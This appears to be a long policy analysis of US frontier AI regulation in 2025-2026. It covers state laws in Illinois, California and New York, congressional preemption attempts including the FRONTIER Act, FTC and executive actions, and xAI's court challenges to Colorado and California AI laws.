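| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
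| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Local rules on frontier AI | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |

The last row concerns venues. Illinois no longer lets Chicago or its other cities adopt their own frontier AI rules. Some companies want Congress to place roughly the same restriction on the states.

### Why AI companies turned to state capitols

In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set rules for frontier AI. By April 2026 it was supporting bills in Illinois, starting with a lenient one, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for a catastrophe unless they had caused it "intentionally or recklessly". Anthropic opposed that bill and supported another, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable for certain harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Both companies then supported SB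 315, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing.

OpenAI calls its new approach "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, explained the reasoning in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States would pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. Lehane considered three elements essential in these laws, namely incident reports, independent audits and a public safety framework with risk assessments. He warned that states would create a patchwork of differing laws if they added much more, and he wanted them to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

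This is venue shopping by companies whose preferred venue, Congress, had stalled. States were passing laws, so a company could resist every bill or help to write a few that matched one another. The second option probably placed little burden on OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took their endorsements as a sign that they did not expect compliance to be onerous. Helping to write the bills also gave them a say in the template. In an opinion piece for the Daily Herald, OpenAI wrote that it had engaged with Illinois policymakers as the bill took shape.

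A dispute in Massachusetts showed that the two companies want different things from the template. The state's Senate passed a bill with stricter language on AI safety, and Anthropic praised it for setting a higher standard. OpenAI objected and asked lawmakers to consider a requirement like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI seemed to want states to go no further than Illinois had. Industry critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back its competitors. Anthropic replies that its proposals apply only to companies earning more than $500 million a year and would not burden start-ups.

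Much of the industry still opposed SB 315, including the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit rule in particular. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

TechNet's objection had some merit. The statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, which welcomed the law, acknowledged that the field's methods still need work. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. But checking a company against its own written framework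 takes less judgement than deciding whether a model is safe. The Illinois emergency agency could also issue guidance in the almost 18 months between signature and the first audits. The national standards that TechNet preferred to wait for would have depended on the federal government.

This kind of opposition became less common during 2026. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, a summary of Politico reporting, said in September that lobbyists were giving up on blocking state laws and asking for consistency among them instead. It described governors as the industry's remaining backstop, citing Hochul's changes as an example. Pressure could still work elsewhere, as when a Utah legislator abandoned a bill that the industry and the White House opposed.

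### Do three states set a national standard?

Supporters of SB 315 argued that three states could now set the rules for the whole country. California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the US population, but lawmakers estimated that they make up about 40% of the national AI market. WTOP reported both figures but did not explain how the 40% was calculated.

That figure matters less than it seems to, because the laws apply regardless of how much a company sells in a state. New York's covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly there. Most of the duties are also hard to confine to one state. When a developer publishes a safety framework to satisfy California, customers in Texas can read it, and it covers the same model they use. By this reasoning, California alone had already set a national standard for disclosure in January 2026. New York and Illinois added shorter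 deadlines, registration, two more attorneys general who can sue and, eventually, audits.

Several law firms agree that a common standard now exists. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, and the National Law Review advises companies to build a single framework for all three laws. However, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". These sources offer legal advice and predictions, and none documents a developer changing its practices in the other 47 states.

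What companies did before the laws existed is better evidence. New York's legislature stated in the amending act that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, as OpenAI had with its Preparedness Framework. So the largest firms seem to follow one policy everywhere, but mainly because the states turned an existing practice into law. This effect is weaker than the one Vogel described, in which California's exhaust limits made carmakers build different cars.

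Duties that companies had not already taken on will be a better test of whether a state law changes what companies do elsewhere. A developer could report an incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, without reporting it to Texas. The Illinois audits may have more effect outside the state, since companies must publish the results and would find it hard to audit a framework for one state alone.

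Other states can also give the standard legal force by copying it. Connecticut used the same computing and revenue thresholds in a 2026 law. The law's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers took effect on 1 October. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Illinois also tried to influence what Congress might do. All three states let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires outside audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could override that condition along with the rest of the law, but Wisor told Transformer that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play" in federal negotiations when states have already passed stronger laws.

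## Washington: attempts to override state laws

California, New York and Illinois could write these laws because Congress had written none. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress could therefore have replaced the state rules or forbidden them, but it did neither from 2023 to 2026. People who wanted federal safety rules and people who wanted to remove state rules faced many of the same obstacles.

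### Why Congress passed no frontier AI law

Senators held a series of closed forums on AI in late 2023, and the House set up a bipartisan task force in 2024, but neither led to a law on frontier models. This is partly because a House bill can go to every committee with authority over some part of it, and AI falls partly under many committees.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that covered frontier models, research funding, cybersecurity, schools and job training. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that a single bill of that scope would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the sponsors split the draft up. The Science Committee approved its bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The bill on frontier models went to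 the Energy and Commerce Committee and, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also to the Science Committee.

Some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Speaker can also block bills, because he largely controls which ones get a floor vote. In September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

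Most bills then need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote, so a minority can block them (the filibuster). Neither party has held 60 seats since 2023. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate in 2023 and 2024, so any law needed support from both parties even without the filibuster. Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, but had only 53 senators.

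The president can veto any bill that passes Congress. The Trump administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, according to the National Law Review. In May 2026, officials considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. The order Trump signed in early June set up only voluntary reviews, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

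Narrower bills have fared better. In May 2025, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to share AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. In April 2026, Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced another bipartisan package, which combined more than 20 earlier proposals. The National Law Review observed that it left open whether federal law should displace state law, who should be liable for harm and what companies must do. Those are the main questions a frontier AI law would have to answer.

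Tsebelis's theory predicts stalemate when many players with widely differing views must agree. It applies to any change in federal law, including a law that would bar states from regulating AI, so opponents of state rules needed a way around the same veto points that had stalled national rules.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

House Republicans made the first attempt in 2025, when they added a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. Section 43201(c), quoted in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that regulated "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Senate rules allow certain budget bills to pass by a simple majority, so the moratorium's supporters did not need any Democratic votes.

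The moratorium's supporters needed nearly all the Republicans but lost them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee forced a vote on removing the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, and Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later. If the moratorium had stayed in, California could not have enforced a law like SB 53 until July 2035. Wiener added the main safety duties to SB 53 eight days after the Senate vote.

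Hung, a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, objects that the moratorium would have suspended state laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule, and would have put no oversight in their place. Hung also doubts that this was constitutional. Courts might have upheld it, since Congress has wide power over interstate commerce. But the lack of a replacement was also a political weakness, because senators who voted for the moratorium would have had to defend removing protections without replacing them.

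Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2026. Congress passes such a bill every year, so it often includes measures that could not pass alone. This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill helps it through committees and on to the floor, but other members can still demand its removal.

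### What the president could do alone

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, telling several federal agencies to use their existing powers to put pressure on the states. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made that objection within days.

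The Justice Department was required to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it did so in January 2026. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal rules, or is otherwise unlawful. The task force can sue, but only a court can strike down a law. The Justice Department joined the legal challenge to Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled.

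The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their funding from BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal programme to extend broadband to places with poor internet access. The condition covered only the money that does not go to building networks. Officials could not apply it until the Commerce Department identified the onerous laws, which the order gave it 90 days to do. The deadline passed on 11 March, and the department had still not finished by May, according to the National Law Review. States with AI laws therefore did not know whether they would lose funding or what they would have to change to keep it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order.

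Senator Ed Markey and other Senate Democrats introduced a bill to block the order. It faced the same Republican Congress and president, so supporters of state rules had no better chance of passing it than their opponents had of passing the moratorium.

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a four-page framework of what it wanted Congress to enact. The framework itself imposes no duties and preempts no state laws. It proposed that states should not regulate the development of AI, penalise developers for other people's illegal use of their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, control over where data centres go, and decisions about their own use of AI. House Republican leaders endorsed the plan, but the Associated Press noted that it would need Democratic votes in the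 Senate. The framework's main effect was to narrow the request, since the moratorium had covered almost all state AI regulation and the framework listed areas that Congress should leave to the states.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also had 90 days to act. It voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026, almost four months late, to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC Act forbids companies to deceive consumers. In the proposed statement, the FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to pursue the aims they give it, so a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological aim may be deceiving them. If a state law requires such steering, the company cannot obey both the state and the FTC, and federal law prevails. In its announcement, the FTC used Colorado's AI Act as its example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent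 of the conflict.

The FTC concedes in the proposal that a company can avoid deceiving people by prominently disclosing what its system is designed to do, which leaves a gap in the theory. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that state laws on transparency, risk management or discrimination could arguably coexist with such disclosure, but that the FTC could try arguing more broadly that these laws obstruct the FTC Act's purpose even without a direct conflict. No court has tested either argument on this statement. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that it cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced, and that judging the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment. EPIC (2026) also denied that the FTC had the authority.

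Even if the FTC won, the effect on frontier safety laws would probably be small, because SB 53 and its counterparts do not dictate how a model answers a question. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November. If the agency adopts it, the statement will explain how the agency intends to enforce the law and will not cancel any state statute.

### Pressure on Republican-led states

A letter with no legal force seems to have stopped a Utah bill more directly than any of these measures. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former sales manager at Google, proposed the bill, HB 286, for the 2026 session. Like SB 53, it required a published safety plan, and it had the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same 15-day deadline for incident reports. It also required a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and were foreseeably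 accessible to minors, and it gave whistleblowers a right to sue.

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate, calling it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, and the session ended on 6 March. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia had withdrawn it.

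The timing suggests that the letter mattered, though it may not have been the only cause. Industry also opposed the bill, and Utah lawmakers passed none of the several AI regulation bills they debated that session. Something similar happened in Florida, where Governor Ron DeSantis supported AI legislation but the Speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, preferred to let federal regulators lead. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026) that people at a "choke point" in state politics get intimidated. This illustrates Immergut's argument about veto points, since the White House had to persuade only the leaders who could stop the bill, not the whole Utah legislature.

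Such pressure works best on politicians who need the president's goodwill, so it did little in California or New York. It also did not stop every Republican-led state from regulating AI. Texas had enacted an AI law in 2025 that mostly covered specific harms and state agencies' use of AI, and its sponsor believed it fitted the White House's approach. Indiana's governor signed a bill that limits automated decisions on health claims. The White House objected most strongly when a Republican state tried to regulate frontier developers.

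Fiefia suffered no obvious political harm. He won a primary for the state Senate on 23 June with 69.5% of the vote against a sitting Republican senator. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027, which would mean a one-year delay for Utah.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it would have imposed federal duties on developers in exchange for preempting state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and let licensed outside auditors check their work every six months. States would have lost for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models, but kept control over how people use them. The draft calls this the "federalization" of state laws. Trahan's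 office confirmed that the preemption would cover the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The labour federation AFL-CIO and consumer groups attacked the preemption clause. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Among Republicans, Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

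Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. A "very large" developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also let a licensed organisation assess whether its precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

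The bill is stricter than the state laws on several points. The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its framework, whereas the bill's assessment would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that defied such an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and one that broke the disclosure or audit rules could pay up to $1 million a day. Any loss of control over a frontier model would be a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

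In exchange, section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states and cities from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. The word "new" might let a state argue that the obligations it already imposes survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause.

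The new clause covers much less than the June draft, which would also have displaced a California law on publishing summaries of training data. But it has no end date, and the June freeze would have ended after three years. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the lack of an end date and to the timing. The ban on state rules would start at once, while companies would have a year to publish a federal framework and the market for licensed assessors might take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement that day, and the federal requirement might not bind anyone until 1 July 2028.

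The bill's ban on state rules also covers more companies than the duties it imposes. Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds an AI model of any size. A state could not require the developer of a smaller, specialised model to disclose its tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the federal bill would not require this either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover such models.

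Many safety advocates still welcomed the bill. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under an earlier name, thought the new text was meaningfully better than the June draft. A research institute that specialises in AI audits wanted Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready. Trahan's office chose these comments to promote the bill, but they show that some supporters of strict rules would consider giving up state laws for a strong enough federal law.

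On 19 November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline that would change section 9(b) to what it calls floor preemption. Floor preemption displaces only state laws weaker than the federal rule, while ceiling preemption also displaces stricter ones. The outline would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

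### One audit rule under a ceiling and a floor

Suppose the FRONTIER Act passes with its yearly audit, which Illinois is already set to require from 2028. Suppose also that a second state requires audits every six months and a third every two years, with all other terms identical to the federal ones.

| State rule | Under a ceiling (July bill) | Under a floor (November outline) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every six months | Displaced; yearly federal audit | Stands |
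| Audit every two years | Displaced; yearly federal audit | Displaced; yearly federal audit |
| Illinois audit, every year | Displaced; yearly federal audit | Depends on the other terms |
| No audit rule | Yearly federal audit | Yearly federal audit |

A federal ceiling and a federal floor have the same effect on states with no rule or a weak one. The choice between them matters only for states that want to go further than Congress, and where the comparison is hard, as with Illinois.

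That comparison is hard because the two laws cover different companies. Illinois, whose threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, would require an audit of a frontier developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years. The federal bill would not, because the company spent less than $1 billion. Under the July bill, nobody would audit this company. The federal bill would, however, cover a start-up that earned $100 million over three years and spent $3 billion, which Illinois does not. Since the Illinois law is more protective for only one of these companies, someone must decide whether to compare whole laws or apply the test company by company. Trahan has not published the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave industry with today's patchwork.

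### The arguments over preemption

In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that federal preemption of differing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which assumes that preemption would lead businesses to adopt AI faster, that faster adoption would raise productivity, and that higher output would bring in more tax. If preemption sped up adoption by only half as much as Wagener assumed, and revenue fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $320 billion. If preemption had no effect on adoption, about $39 billion would remain.

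The estimate is even less informative about frontier safety laws. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Most state AI bills that year dealt with matters such as deepfakes and chatbots, and the FRONTIER Act would leave many such laws in place. The frontier laws apply to a handful of rich companies and closely resemble one another, so differences between them are unlikely to slow the spread of AI through the economy by much.

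There are better arguments for one national rule than that number. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel on 1 December that states may define the same product differently or impose conflicting requirements, as when one law requires websites to verify ages and another restricts the personal information they would need to do it. Small companies are the least equipped to sort this out, and some may withdraw from a state. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would also not stop at a state border, and the federal government can do things that no state can, such as halting a dangerous model nationwide. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

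*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the July bill as a bargain in which developers get a single standard and the public gets audits and oversight that most states have not enacted. A company that expected stricter laws from one state after another might accept much tougher federal duties to end the uncertainty. If the federal law set only a minimum that states could exceed, the company would take on those duties and still face uncertainty about state laws.

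The main argument against a ceiling is that rules need updating after the law passes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the panel. Within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, California discovered that the law's definition of an incident had missed a serious attack, and by November 2026 state officials had drafted a stricter rule. Under the July bill, California could not adopt that rule, and only Congress could fix a gap in the federal definition. The bill would let a new Commerce Department official update what safety frameworks must contain. But the official could only raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, so regulation could reduce the number of companies covered but not increase it.

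Butler proposed getting most of the uniformity without a ceiling on state rules. Congress would match the strongest protections in state law, and courts would resolve any direct conflicts in the usual way. States would then have less reason to add rules of their own, though they still could.

A national rule on catastrophic risk makes more sense than fifty state rules, and the July bill is in many respects stronger than any state's law. But a permanent ceiling on state rules relies on Congress to keep the federal rule up to date, and Congress failed to pass even a first version in more than three years. It would be safer to set a federal floor, or a ceiling that takes effect only when the federal duties do and later expires.

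### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. The National Law Review now considers Congress far less likely to preempt state laws, since most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

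Stopping preemption is easier than passing a safety law because a majority in either chamber can block a bill. To pass a safety law, Democrats need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoes it, they need two thirds of both chambers, which is 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than they have. Democrats also disagree about liability, licensing and taxation. They could attach a safety measure to a spending or defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption, but it could likewise be removed.

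Trahan has to choose whether the FRONTIER Act should set a floor. A floor makes the bill more attractive to House Democrats but gives Republicans and companies less reason to support it. The July version had three Democratic and three Republican sponsors, a balance that would help in the Senate and with the president. Trahan will have to reintroduce the bill either way, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January.

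On 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, and Schruers expected only some movement. Seventeen months after the Senate removed the moratorium, no federal statute overrides the states' frontier laws. But Trump will control the Justice Department until January 2029, so opponents of those laws can still ask judges to block them.

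## The courts: companies sue states, and families sue companies

The first state AI law that the Justice Department challenged in court was Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and had little to do with catastrophic risk. It was also the first broad AI law in any state, and its opponents stopped it without any judge ruling on whether it was lawful.

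Courts can act only when someone with an injury, or a credible fear of one, sues, so a case usually begins after a legislature has passed a law or a product has hurt someone. A judgment binds the parties to the case, although lower courts must follow the reasoning of higher courts. A case can take years, so companies challenging a law often ask first for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the law until the case ends. To get one, they generally have to show that they are likely to win.

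### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

The act would have placed duties on developers, who build AI systems, and on deployers, who use them to make decisions about people. Both would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The act's definition, quoted in the National Law Review, covers unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Only the state attorney general could have enforced the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

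Polis had reservations when he signed the act, and within a month he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they hoped to revise it. In August 2025, Weiser called the act "really problematic" and complained that nobody had consulted him before it passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025).

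A bill to amend and delay the act died in the legislature in May 2025, and Polis called a special session that August. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) describes two rival bills in that session, one backed by industry and the other by consumer advocates. Rodriguez, who championed the consumer bill, could not find a version that everyone would accept, so he reduced it to a delay of the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Oduro warned that this gave technology companies another session to weaken or repeal the act.

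xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court in Colorado on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department, which had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, joined the case on 24 April. This was its first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Also on 24 April, xAI, the department and Weiser asked the court to pause the case and enforcement of the act, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April.

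The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order in full. Under the order, Weiser may not penalise or even investigate any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling. xAI need not make the request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The order is not limited to xAI, so it protects other companies too, and it also covers any replacement for the act that the legislature passed in the same session. Chung did not consider whether the act was constitutional, and noted that xAI did not oppose the pause and that the pause would save the parties the cost of litigating.

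The pause changed the bargaining in the legislature, whose session was due to end on 13 May. Before the pause, legislators who preferred the original act could block any change and wait for the act to take effect on 30 June. Afterwards, blocking changes would have left them with an act that nobody could enforce. A replacement, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

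xAI's suit was not the only cause of the replacement, and may not have been the main one. The new text reflected the advice of a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* notes, and the group had published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued. Rodriguez himself described the first act as "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). But two earlier attempts at a revision had failed, so the suit probably made agreement easier.

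The following comparison draws mainly on Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No such duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
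| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| What developers must tell deployers | Uses, limits, and how they tested for and reduced discrimination | Uses, limits, types of training data, and how to review outputs |
| After a decision that goes against someone | Explanation, correction of data, and an appeal with human review where feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of factual data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
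| Protection for companies | A defence for those that followed a recognised framework and fixed violations | 60 days to fix a violation, where possible, until 2030 |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The original act would have made companies look for discrimination before it hurt anyone. Under the replacement, people mostly have to discover and contest bad decisions themselves. Jones Walker still expects parts of the new act to be harder to put into practice, because reviewers will need training and the authority to overrule the system. Broadband Breakfast reported that the privacy group EPIC objected to the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements".

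Neither xAI nor the Justice Department has won or lost in Colorado. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggested that the replacement act might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving nothing in them for a court to decide. The state adopted its final rules in the second half of November 2026, and xAI now has 28 days to seek an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, more than 31 months after Polis signed the original act, but the attorney general may not be able to enforce them until some time later. The order does not cover what happens if xAI never files.

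### The constitutional arguments

xAI argued that Colorado was compelling it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company presents Grok's answers as its own expression and claims that it would have to alter them to match the state's views on race and fairness. It objected to the disclosure duties for the same reason.

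The claim about Grok's answers is weaker than the objection to the disclosures. The act's duty of care covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. An employer who uses Grok to rank applicants is making a hiring decision, and discrimination law has applied to hiring decisions for decades. The disclosure rule, however, would have required a company to describe its product in terms of "algorithmic discrimination", a concept it disputes. That requirement is harder to defend than one to publish plain facts.

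The Justice Department relied only on the Equal Protection Clause, which prevents states from treating people differently by race without a very strong justification. It argued that the act made companies liable for statistical disparities they never intended. Companies would then adjust their models by race or sex to avoid liability, the department said, and where places are limited, helping one group means discriminating against another. It also challenged an exemption for systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

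Its first argument depends on a guess about how companies would comply. They can often reduce a disparity without sorting anyone by race, for example by dropping a hiring criterion that does not predict performance. The act also covered only "unlawful" differences. The exemption was harder for Colorado to defend, since the Supreme Court has become hostile to racial preferences. But it applied to widening a pool of applicants or customers, and did not mention choosing among them. Now that the duty of care is gone, little of the law remains for either argument to apply to. Both also have little bearing on frontier safety laws, which do not deal with discrimination.

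xAI's argument about interstate commerce could matter more for AI safety. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not burden such trade far more than its own local benefit justifies. xAI is incorporated in Nevada, has its headquarters in California and has no Colorado office. It complained that the act applied to any use of AI that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever that use took place. Opponents could say much the same of New York's law, which covers any frontier model deployed even partly in the state.

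This argument has a poor recent record. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork comes from other states. xAI's complaint acknowledges that Grok has many registered users and some business customers in Colorado, so the state was not regulating only conduct outside its borders. A judge might still find the cost of retraining a model for the whole country excessive, but xAI would need evidence of that cost.

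The company's last argument was that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" were too vague to obey. To have the right to sue, it also had to argue in the same complaint that Grok met that definition. Both claims can be true, since a definition can be clear in one case and unclear in others, but the second makes the claim of general vagueness less convincing.

### xAI's case against California

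xAI has made a similar free speech argument in California and has so far lost. AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a general summary of their training data. xAI sued three days before it took effect. Besides compelled speech, it argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI an injunction on 5 March. The judge found that xAI had a right to sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But the judge wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that the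 judge decided only that xAI had not earned emergency relief, not whether the law is constitutional.

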